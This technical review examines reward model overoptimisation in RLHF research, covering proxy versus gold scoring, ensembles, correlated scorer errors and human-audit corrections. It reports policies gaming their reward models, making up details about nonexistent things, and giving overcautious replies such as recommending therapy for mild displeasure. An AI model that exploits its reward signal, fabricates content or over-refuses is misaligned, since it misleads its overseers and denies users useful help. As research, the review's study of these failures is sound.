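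A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence the oracle's score was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and later experiments with other settings got different results.

### What a simulated truth leaves out

One of the paper's examples shows how the oracle's ground truth can differ from a person's judgement. The table gives some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

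| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy's score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a description of its winds | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the proxy stopped choosing it once there were enough alternatives. The oracle correctly marks the tornado down, but it scores the pothole above the sponge, so the simulation counts the pothole as an improvement. The simulation can't detect this kind of mistake, though a single riddle is weak evidence about the oracle's average, and Gao and colleagues point out that scores for individual questions follow no clean trend.

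Suppose people's judgement of a response is T and the oracle's score is T + u, where u is the oracle's error. A proxy trained on the oracle's labels has that error as well as its own, e, so its score is T + u + e. With the same variances as in the earlier calculation, using the proxy to pick the best of 10 responses raises the proxy's score by 2.18, the oracle's by 1.63 and people's judgement by 1.09. A third of the gain in the oracle's score therefore comes from the oracle's own error.

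Gao and colleagues name this second mismatch, between the labels and what people want, as the main limitation of their work. They also suspect that the simulation may not carry over to real settings because reward models resemble one another. In their experiment, the oracle, the proxies and the policy all came from the GPT-3 family. People aren't trained the way language models are, so a proxy may differ from human judgement more than it differs from another GPT-3 model, or in different ways. Quality as judged by people could then peak at a different distance, possibly while the oracle's score is still rising.

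They also doubted that their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and thought the formulas might fail for policies that could. The curves are therefore better evidence of the shape of overoptimisation, a rise followed by a fall, than of how much training a current model can take.

They also make a prediction about training in rounds, where researchers collect fresh labels on the latest policy's responses and train a new reward model each time. If the coefficients stay constant and the total distance d is divided evenly over k rounds, the formula gives an extra gain of βd · log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the benefit of each extra round shrinks quickly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also simulates reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a gold reward model, fits this pattern. Overoptimisation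 weakened with each round as the proxies came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, but it left less room to optimise.

### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without treating any reward model as ground truth. They split their human comparisons in half, trained reward models on each half, optimised policies against a model from the first half, and scored those policies with models from the second. They did this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

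The reward models trained on the two halves gave nearly the same scores early in training. In the run described in most detail, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the training reward model giving the higher average. The gap widened at higher scores and was smaller with larger reward models. The 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave low scores to policies trained against small reward models.

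Such a gap is good evidence that a policy has exploited its reward model. The lack of a gap is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the researchers caution that both reward models may fail in the same places. The two halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who had the same instructions, and largely the same language models wrote the responses, so splitting the data separates only the errors that come from the particular comparisons each reward model was trained on.

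In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.6, the training reward model's score rises by 1.88, the held-out model's by 1.63 and the target by 1.26. The two models' gains differ by 0.25, but the training model overstates the gain in the target by 0.63. Comparing the two models would therefore reveal 40 per cent of the overstatement, and less if their errors were more strongly correlated.

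Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data are a likely example of shared error. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to overoptimising harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training comparisons, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model could learn from them what to avoid, but hardly anything about what a very good reply to a difficult request looks like. Reward models trained on either half of the data would have had the same gap.

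In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the split-data test with best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning. They used helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's dataset (HH-RLHF) and SHP, a collection of ranked human-written answers. They built an unusual kind of reward model, in which GPT-4 rated each response on a list of features, such as clarity, and a linear regression turned the ratings into a score. They trained two such models on separate halves of the data, used the first to pick among responses from a small language model, and measured how far its scores exceeded the second's.

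On SHP, the model with only five features did best when used to choose responses. Going from five features to fifty raised accuracy on SHP's test pairs from 61.9 to 67.9 per cent, but when GPT-4 Turbo compared the chosen responses with randomly selected ones, the win rate fell from 65.1 to 55 per cent. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that the preferences in SHP vary so much that models with more features learn noise. On HH-RLHF, the same change raised accuracy from 63.6 to 68.1 per cent and lowered the win rate only from 83 to 80 per cent.

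The contrast may come from who wrote the training responses. HH-RLHF contains text from language models, like the responses in the test, whereas the SHP models learned from human writing and then had to judge machine text. The two reward models in this test also have more in common than those in Bai and colleagues' test. Both depend on GPT-4's ratings of the same features, so if GPT-4 overrates a response, both scores rise and no gap appears.

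### Combining several reward models

Training a policy against several reward models at once should make it harder for the policy to exploit errors peculiar to any one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a simulation like Gao and colleagues'. The oracle was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against groups of five much smaller proxies. They trained each proxy on the same data but with a different random seed. In half the experiments, they also flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

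They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (a coefficient times the variance of the scores). Suppose four proxies give one response a score of 1 and a faulty fifth gives it 4, while all five give another response 1.4. The first response ranks higher by the mean (1.6 to 1.4), but the second ranks higher by the lowest score (1.4 to 1) and by the penalised mean (1.4 to 0.88 with a coefficient of 0.5).

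In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the oracle's score never fell when responses were chosen by the ensemble's lowest score or penalised mean. It did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final score over the average for a single proxy by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70).

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Ensembles reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and the final score was lower. The KL penalty therefore helped more here than it had for Gao and colleagues, mainly because a small one was enough with an ensemble.

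An ensemble can remove only the errors on which its members differ. In the running example, the members share an error variance of 0.3, and each has a further 0.2 of its own. Averaging five members cuts the 0.2 to 0.04 but leaves the shared 0.3 unchanged. Best-of-10 then raises T by 1.33 instead of 1.26, and even an infinite ensemble would reach only 1.35. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues in which a policy could still exploit a misleading feature when every member of the ensemble rewarded it. An oracle trained in the same way would also reward that feature.

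### Recent comparisons of proxy and gold scores

In their own method, Ono and colleagues use a single reward model and try to find the responses it scores unreliably. They build on Dr.GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A faulty reward model does the most damage when it gets the sign of the advantage wrong, because training then reinforces a response that it should suppress.

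For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flipped:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the advantage, h is the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the response's score, and h̄ is the group's average of h. The bars around h − h̄ denote its length. A small Δ means a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold that depends on the batch. If ε is 0.2, a response with a Δ of 1 keeps 80 per cent of its influence and one with a Δ of 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. A Δ of 0.1 gives a weight of −1, so training moves the policy in the opposite direction.

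The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's responses above a human-written reference. BSPO and AdvPO are two other remedies for overoptimisation. "Ensemble" is Coste and colleagues' penalised mean of the scores from three smaller reward models.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
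| None (starting policy) | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Ono and colleagues' method | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse. On summaries, the gold score under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy's score kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 per cent, which is close to chance. With the new method, the accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The new method still needed the KL penalty, since its gold score also collapsed when the penalty was very small.

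The ensemble did much worse here than in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and with Pythia the trained policy scored below the starting policy. The ensemble's smaller members may be part of the reason, but Ono and colleagues report that larger ones did not help on that task. Both studies used a gold model for scoring, so the benefit of an ensemble depends on other parts of the setting too.

The settings for every method were chosen by its win rate under the gold model. This treats the methods alike, but it means the gold model influenced which policies it later scored. If ten settings were equally good and each measured win rate had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 3 points better than it was, on average. That is much smaller than the 13-point lead over AdvPO in the first column but larger than the 2.2-point lead in the last.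 A developer working with human preferences would also have no gold model for choosing the settings.

In a study of story writing, Raychev and colleagues tracked each policy's rating from both the judge that trained it and a gold evaluator. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, training kept pushing the policy towards the judge's preferences while the policy's gold rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold evaluator would prefer a story from the peak checkpoint to one from the final checkpoint about 85 per cent of the time. A policy trained against a judge of the same kind that had no special training peaked lower but finished higher, at 542.

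Across the eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. This is consistent with the finding that large and small policies peak at the same KL divergence, because a larger policy may reach that divergence in fewer steps.

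Two training methods can rank differently at the last checkpoint than at their peak gold scores. Finding the peak requires the gold scores, and choosing it after the fact overstates how well the method performs. A fair comparison shows the whole gold-score curve or fixes a stopping rule that uses only information a developer would have.

Raychev and colleagues found that weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model fifty-fold raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, whereas Ono and colleagues saw a collapse when the penalty was too small. The results probably differ because the policies had moved different distances from their starting models. The largest KL divergence that Raychev and colleagues recorded at these peaks was 0.9, compared with about 100 where the gold score began to fall in the summary experiment. The two studies may compute KL differently, and Raychev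 and colleagues smoothed their values before plotting them, but a difference that large suggests that their policies were still improving while those in the summary experiment had passed their best score.

### Reward errors that help training

In the normal model, every error in the training reward model wastes optimisation effort. This is right for best-of-n, but training also changes which responses the policy will produce next, so an error can occasionally help. Raychev and colleagues saved checkpoints of one judge during its training. A checkpoint that matched 79.2 per cent of the gold labels trained a policy that the gold evaluator rated higher than the one trained by a later checkpoint, which matched 82.3 per cent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) reports experiments on a public preference dataset relabelled by a ground-truth reward model, and also concludes that more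 accurate reward models are not necessarily better teachers.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how a common response that is slightly better than average can gain probability faster than a rare one that is excellent. In the simplest version of its theory, a response's tendency to become more likely depends on its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's average reward.

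Suppose a policy gives a poor response 35 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 60 per cent and an excellent one 5 per cent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.35. The push that training gives each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for the mediocre response and 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03 for the excellent one, so training at first favours the mediocre response almost three to one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.05, the push on the mediocre response becomes −0.03 and the push on the excellent one rises to 0.05, so the mistake makes training favour the excellent response.

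Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, a policy can stay near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. They also say that a wrong score usually has little effect if it is still below the policy's average, because training suppresses the response anyway, or if the policy almost never gives that response. Errors do harm when they give a poor response a high reward. They also do harm when they give it a mediocre one, because the policy may then stay near that response.

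Safety training seems a good place to look for this effect. A bare refusal of a dangerous request is acceptable, easy to learn and soon very common. A reply that also talks the user out of the plan is better but rarer. A reward model that slightly underrated bare refusals might lead a policy to the better reply, as long as it rated dangerous answers even lower. None of these studies tested this, and the proofs cover a policy much simpler than a language model, with a single prompt and each training step calculated exactly.

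The exception applies only to the reward model used for training. If the oracle underrates bare refusals, that error doesn't improve any policy, and the oracle's harmlessness scores are wrong. The theory is also relevant to choosing a training reward model, because ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues devised versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it would do to training from a given starting policy. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though in some settings the correlation was still weak.

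## Checking the oracle against people and other scorers

An experimenter who has scored a set of policies with an oracle can also have people or other scorers judge some of the same answers. Dai and colleagues used their unified reward and cost models, GPT-4, and people to evaluate Alpaca and the three Beaver chat models they trained from it. The test prompts included new ones written for the 14 harm categories, questions from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the red-team prompts from each round.

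### Dai and colleagues' three evaluators

Dai and colleagues plotted the unified models' scores for each policy, with one point per response. Alpaca's responses split almost evenly around zero cost. After the first round of training, the points shift towards lower costs, and after the second, fewer lie above zero. In the third round, they move towards higher reward, and most stay below zero cost, which is the safe side.

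GPT-4 and the human evaluators compared two policies' answers to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues converted these comparisons into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table shows the gain from Alpaca to the third-round Beaver policy, and the win rate over Alpaca that each gain implies on the usual Elo scale.

| Quality | Evaluator | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
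|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 237.98 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 ratings almost consistent. Both show large gains in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the sizes of the gains differ. People preferred the Beaver policy's answers for helpfulness by about eight to one, and GPT-4 by about four to one. Helpfulness improved more than harmlessness in the human ratings, but less in GPT-4's.

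The instructions may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 received a list of nine factors for helpfulness, including politeness, creativity and references to reliable sources, whereas the annotation guidelines for people stress clarity, relevance and quality. Wachi and colleagues saw GPT-4 err in the other direction, rating cautious policies as more helpful than the researchers did. An experimenter therefore can't use the gap between GPT-4 and people in one study to correct another.

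Crowdworkers also marked each response as safe or harmful. The harmful share fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca to 2.45 per cent for the final, third-round policy. The cost model similarly scored about half of Alpaca's responses above zero, but this match is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks, because misses and false alarms roughly cancel when half the responses are harmful. If the unified cost model, which is 85.83 per cent accurate, made errors equally often on safe and harmful responses, it would classify 52 per cent of Alpaca's responses and 16 per cent of the final policy's as harmful. Only the second figure is far from the crowdworkers' result, so a check on Alpaca alone would hide the model's errors.

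The human labels are also better evidence of improvement than the cost plots. The second and third rounds trained the policy to bring its average cost below −3, as measured by that round's cost model. The unified cost model was trained on the same comparisons as those models, so it would probably have given lower costs even if the policy had partly learned to exploit their errors. The crowdworkers read the actual answers, but they were working for Dai and colleagues, and another group with a narrower idea of harm might have reported a smaller fall.

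### Adding other automatic scorers

Researchers often check an oracle with a second or third automatic scorer. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposed D²O, a training method that uses only the responses annotators rejected. It makes those responses less likely and replaces the preferred responses, which Duan and colleagues consider too noisy to imitate, with the policy's own samples. They scored the results with the Beaver models and two general reward models trained on other data, and asked GPT-4 to compare each policy with Alpaca. The table shows some of the policies. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model.

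| Policy | Beaver cost (lower is safer) | Beaver reward | First general model | Second general model | GPT-4 wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | 2.08 | |
| SimPO | −0.57 | −2.98 | −2.01 | 2.10 | 28.70% |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | −1.97 | 2.14 | 32.43% |
| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | −1.49 | 2.25 | 40.20% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 2.24 | 61.82% |

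D²O made Alpaca safer according to the Beaver cost model but less helpful according to the Beaver reward model, while both general models gave it a higher score than Alpaca. The general models were scoring answers to risky prompts, where a safer answer is often the better one overall. Across all 12 policies that Duan and colleagues tested, the first general model's average scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the Beaver harmlessness scores and no positive correlation with the Beaver helpfulness scores, so on these prompts it was in effect a second harmlessness scorer. Its higher score for D²O confirms that the policy became safer, but is little evidence of whether helpfulness fell.

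The SimPO row shows why a second scorer is useful. SimPO's Beaver reward is almost nine points above Alpaca's, while no other policy gained even two. An experimenter with only that scorer would conclude that SimPO had made the model much more helpful. But SimPO's results on the other scorers are unremarkable, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to Alpaca's in fewer than three comparisons out of ten. These results are a good reason to read SimPO's answers before believing the Beaver score, though they don't prove it wrong, because none of the other scorers measures helpfulness alone.

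GPT-4's win rates also need careful interpretation because it rated many comparisons as ties. One weakened version of D²O won 21.81 per cent of its comparisons with Alpaca but won or tied 80.22 per cent.

Duan and colleagues also had two annotators rate 600 responses, 200 each from Alpaca, D²O and DPO trained on the full dataset, without knowing which policy had written each one. The annotators rated D²O as the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO. This matches the Beaver scores for D²O and DPO, including their near tie in helpfulness. The annotators did not rate responses from SimPO, although its scores were the most important to check.

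### Measuring agreement between scorers

Researchers who use several scorers often report how well they agree. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, took responses from models without safety training and had five other models correct them. Three reward models then scored the original and the corrected response, and the majority decided which was better. Azmat and colleagues measured agreement between the three with Fleiss' kappa:

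κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of cases in which two scorers agree, averaged over all pairs of scorers. E is the share expected if each scorer voted at random with the same overall frequencies. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Averaged over three starting models, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, depending on the correcting model and the prompts. It tended to be lower where the corrected responses won more often. On BeaverTails prompts, one correcting model's responses won 98.66 per cent of the time with a kappa of 0.14, while another's won 48.39 per cent of the time with a kappa of 0.38. Azmat and colleagues conclude that scorers agree more when the response that needed correcting contains harm.

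The lower kappa could also result from the formula's correction for chance agreement, since reward models that agree far more often can still have a lower kappa. If each model chooses the corrected response 95 per cent of the time, two of them will agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.14 means that they agree about 92 per cent of the time. If each chooses it half the time, a kappa of 0.38 means that they agree only 69 per cent of the time.

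A low kappa still matters to an experimenter who is mainly interested in rare failures. In the first case, when one reward model scores the corrected response below the original, a second does the same only about 18 per cent of the time. Scores from either model would indicate that the correcting model usually works, but the two would produce very different lists of the responses on which it fails.

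Azmat and colleagues also used a panel of three LLM judges, prompted to pick the response free of harmful content. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, the judges gave a Llama chat model's corrections a win rate of 95.20 per cent and a Mistral chat model's 94.35 per cent. The reward models reversed the order, with 75.30 per cent for Llama and 86.33 per cent for Mistral. The reward models were not instructed to consider only harm, so both panels may have been correct by their own criteria.

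### Why agreement between related scorers is weak evidence

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged the scores of two gold models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning to optimise policies against proxies trained on gold labels. Their policies had one to two billion parameters. They call any rise in the proxy's score that the gold score doesn't match "rent", a term from economics for income gained without producing anything of value. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was rent. The gold score had levelled off by then but had not fallen much.

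The two gold models have a correlation of 0.925 and agree on 91.4 per cent of response pairs. This agreement offers only limited reassurance because both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One is built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, but both were presumably trained on much the same preference data. If that data favours confident answers, for example, both models will favour them too.

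Suppose that two such models each agree with people on 75 per cent of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other on only 62.5 per cent of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). If they agree on 91.4 per cent, they must both be wrong on about 20.7 per cent of pairs, which is more than four-fifths of each model's mistakes. The second model would then detect few of the first one's errors, and would seem to confirm most gains that came from exploiting them.

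Wang and colleagues also checked the gold score against unrelated models. Two LLM judges from Google's Gemma 4 family agreed with it on 85.4 and 86.4 per cent of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0 per cent of the pairs it decided. However, it often chose the same position, first or second, after the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Counting those cases as half agreements lowers its figure to about 79 per cent. Agreement between unrelated models is better evidence than the 91.4 per cent, but all of them learned from large amounts of similar text, and none can replace a human reader.

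They also found that reward models score policies built on their own base model about 0.1 standard deviations higher, an advantage that barely grew during training. Such a bias cancels out when the same scorer is used to compare a policy before and after training, but it distorts comparisons between a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. All their proxies were trained on the same preference data, so the experiment isolates the effect of a shared base model and doesn't measure the harm from shared labels.

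In one part of the study, the researchers used the gold score in training. For some responses, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response too much. They call these checks audits, but no people took part. Because the policies had now trained partly on the gold score, unrelated judges were essential for evaluating them. The researchers therefore used the policies' win rate over the starting policy, as scored by the Gemma judges, as their main result.

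| Gold checks during training | Final gold score | Judges' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| A random 20% of responses | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| About 8%, where two proxies disagreed most | 1.67 | 73.1% |
| Every response | 2.24 | 75.7% |

Random checks clearly improved the gold score and targeted checks did not, but the judges rated the targeted checks slightly higher. Someone who saw only the gold scores would have chosen the method the judges rated lower, even though the same gold models were a sensible measure in the runs without checks.

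Even an unrelated scorer can miss a problem if the test prompts don't trigger it. Wang and colleagues gave their policies questions on 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels. Policies trained against one proxy made up details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. The gold models scored made-up details clearly lower than honest admissions of ignorance, but the average gold score barely reflected the problem. Ordinary test prompts rarely involve nonexistent things, so changing the prompts was more useful here than adding another scorer would have been.

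### When people disagree with the gold models

One objection to this checking is that people make mistakes too. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the choices of eight gold reward models from the top of RewardBench.

| Gold models that agreed with the human label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
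|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% |

For more than a quarter of the pairs, fewer than half of the gold models agreed with the human label. Yeh and colleagues attributed this mainly to faulty labels. To test this, they had three new annotators judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups and explain their choices. The new annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The more gold models had agreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it. Where all eight gold models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, the label was plainly wrong in 64 per cent of cases. In one, a user who had mentioned board games asked for other date ideas, and the original annotator preferred the response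 that suggested board games again.

The other reading is that much of the disagreement is over comparisons with no right answer, or comes from errors in the gold models. The new annotators often marked both responses in a harmlessness pair as bad. Neither the original annotation nor the gold models allowed for that judgment, and a forced choice between two bad responses may favor either one. The new annotators disagreed among themselves usually because they had different thresholds, used different criteria, or were judging questions that depend on taste, such as where to go on holiday.

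The committee is also open to doubt because it included PairRM, which almost always scored the harmful answer above the refusal in RewardBench's tests of offensive and dangerous requests. PairRM can therefore prevent full agreement when an annotator rightly prefers a refusal, which may partly explain why all eight gold models supported the label in only 22 per cent of harmlessness pairs.

The eight gold models' votes also aren't independent. If each model were right 75 per cent of the time, a quarter of the human labels were wrong, and the models' errors were independent, all eight would disagree with the human label in only 2.5 per cent of pairs. The actual figure is 7.11 per cent, so the models tend to vote together. Some of this agreement is harmless, since good models will all get an easy pair right, but some of it probably comes from training on the same data.

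Each reading seems to fit a different part of the quarter. If every gold model disagrees with a label, the label is fairly likely to be wrong, because the new annotators usually found a mistake in such cases. The larger group, where one to three gold models agreed with the label, contains many pairs that are hard to judge. These proportions are rough because the annotators checked only 20 helpfulness and 20 harmlessness pairs from each group. Yeh and colleagues also trained a model on a cleaned version of the data, and it won or tied 77 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on the original. That supports the cleaning, but GPT-4 judged the comparisons and may share the gold models' preferences.

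One person's label is a poor standard for judging a single score. It is better to have three people label each response, let them say when two responses are equally bad, and use the majority label. Careful labels like these are expensive, but an experimenter may need only a few hundred.

### Correcting the oracle with a small human audit

An experimenter with thousands of oracle scores and a few hundred human labels can combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in the journal *Science* in 2023. It is called prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to evaluating AI models. The simplest version adds the oracle's average error to its average score:

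corrected average = average of O over all responses + average of (H − O) over the audited responses

O is the oracle's verdict on a response and H is the human verdict. When estimating the rate of unsafe responses, each is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If people find that the oracle marked more unsafe responses as safe than safe responses as unsafe, the second term is positive and the estimate rises.

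Suppose an oracle scores 2,000 responses from a policy before safety training and 2,000 after it, and the share it scores as unsafe falls from 50 to 5 per cent. People then audit a random 200 responses from each set.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share according to the oracle | 50% | 5% |
| Unsafe responses that it missed, out of 200 | 16 | 14 |
| Safe responses that it flagged, out of 200 | 12 | 2 |
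| Correction | +2 points | +6 points |
| Corrected unsafe share | 52% | 11% |

After correcting for the oracle's mistakes, the fall is 41 points instead of 45. The oracle made 28 mistakes on the untrained policy and 16 on the trained one. On the untrained policy, the misses and false alarms mostly cancelled out. On the trained policy, nearly all the mistakes were misses, perhaps because training had removed the blatant failures and left the subtle ones.

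The experimenter has to audit both policies, because applying the first policy's two-point correction to both would leave the fall at 45 points. The experimenter also has to read responses that the oracle didn't flag. In the audit of the trained policy, people agreed with the oracle on eight of the ten responses it flagged. Checking only those ten would have lowered the estimated unsafe share from 5 to 4 per cent, but the better estimate is 11 per cent.

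### How precise the corrected figure is

The uncertainty has two parts, one from the oracle's average and one from the audit:

variance of the corrected average ≈ Var(O)/N + Var(H − O)/n

N is the number of responses that the oracle scored, and n is the number that people audited. In the example, the standard error is about 2.9 points before training and 2.0 after it. The standard error of the fall is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.5 points. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated fall, from 34 to 48 points.

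The audit confirms that training made the policy much safer, but it doesn't prove that the oracle overestimated the improvement, because the oracle's original 45 is inside this interval. Showing a four-point overestimate would take an audit of about 520 responses from each policy. The audit gives much stronger evidence that the oracle's unsafe share for the trained policy, 5 per cent, is too low, since the corrected share has an interval of about 7 to 15 per cent. A developer deciding whether to release the policy would care more about its unsafe share than about the size of the fall.

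The interval rests on several assumptions:

- The audited responses are a random sample of those that the oracle scored. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most work on the method assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers. An auditor who keeps looking wherever failures have turned up needs a different formula.
- The responses are independent. If the policy answered each prompt ten times, those answers tend to fail together, and the experimenter should treat each prompt as one unit. If both policies answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt may narrow the interval.
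- Nobody used the audited labels to train the oracle or to move its threshold. Otherwise its errors in the audit would be smaller than its errors elsewhere.
- There are enough errors for the normal approximation. With only two false alarms and 14 misses, the interval for the trained policy is already rough. If the oracle and the auditors happened to agree on all 200 responses, the formula would give the correction an uncertainty of zero, which is plainly wrong.

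The formula also treats human verdicts as correct. If the auditors wrongly call 3 per cent of safe responses unsafe, they will add nearly three percentage points to the unsafe share of a very safe policy, and a larger audit with the same auditors won't remove the error. Auditors shouldn't know which policy wrote a response or how the oracle scored it, since either could influence them. Using several readers per response helps with careless mistakes, but if they all share an unusual idea of harm, the corrected figure will still reflect it.

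### When the oracle's scores add little

In the example, using the same 400 human labels without the oracle would have estimated the fall with a margin of 8.2 points instead of 6.9. Reaching 6.9 without the oracle would take about 280 labels per policy, so the oracle saves around 80 per policy. The saving is modest because the oracle is wrong fairly often, and each error adds to the variance of H − O.

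A less accurate oracle can make the estimate worse. If the experimenter wants the win rate between two policies that are about equally good, each human vote has a variance of 0.25. With the correction, the variance of H − O is roughly the share of pairs on which the oracle and people disagree. If they disagree on more than a quarter of pairs, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on human votes alone. The unified Beaver reward model matched 73.95 per cent of the annotators' choices, so it disagreed on about 26 per cent and would make the estimate slightly less precise.

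*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives a real example of this, estimating language models' win rates from human votes and GPT-5.2 labels, which matched the votes only 68.34 per cent of the time. For two equally good models, the plain correction with such a judge would have a variance of about 0.32 per vote, compared with 0.25 for the human votes alone.

One remedy is to give the oracle less weight. A refinement called PPI++ does this by multiplying every O in the formula by a weight, usually between 0 (which ignores the oracle) and 1 (which gives the original formula), chosen to minimise the variance. For a judge that matches people 68.34 per cent of the time, the best weight is about 0.37, which cuts the variance by about 13 per cent compared with human votes alone. A hundred human votes would then give the same precision as about 116 without the oracle. In the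 safety example, the best weight for each policy is about 0.65, and the margin on the fall shrinks from 6.9 to 6.3 points.

The other remedy is to use the judge selectively. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains classifiers to predict from the text of a prompt and its two responses whether the judge will agree with people, so that it can filter out comparisons the judge is likely to get wrong. A safety experiment could similarly rely on a harm oracle for blatant cases and send borderline ones to people. The human auditors would still have to read a random sample of the cases classified as blatant, because the oracle may misclassify some.

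## Judging a reported gain

A published gain can come from better answers, from training on the scorer, or from the choice of which results to report. Five questions help a reader tell these apart:

1. Did the scorer train the policy or label its training data? If it did either, its scores show how well the training worked, but they can't stand in for people's judgement.
2. Did every baseline have the same access to the scorer? A baseline is an existing method used for comparison, and one that never trained on the scorer is at a disadvantage against one that did.
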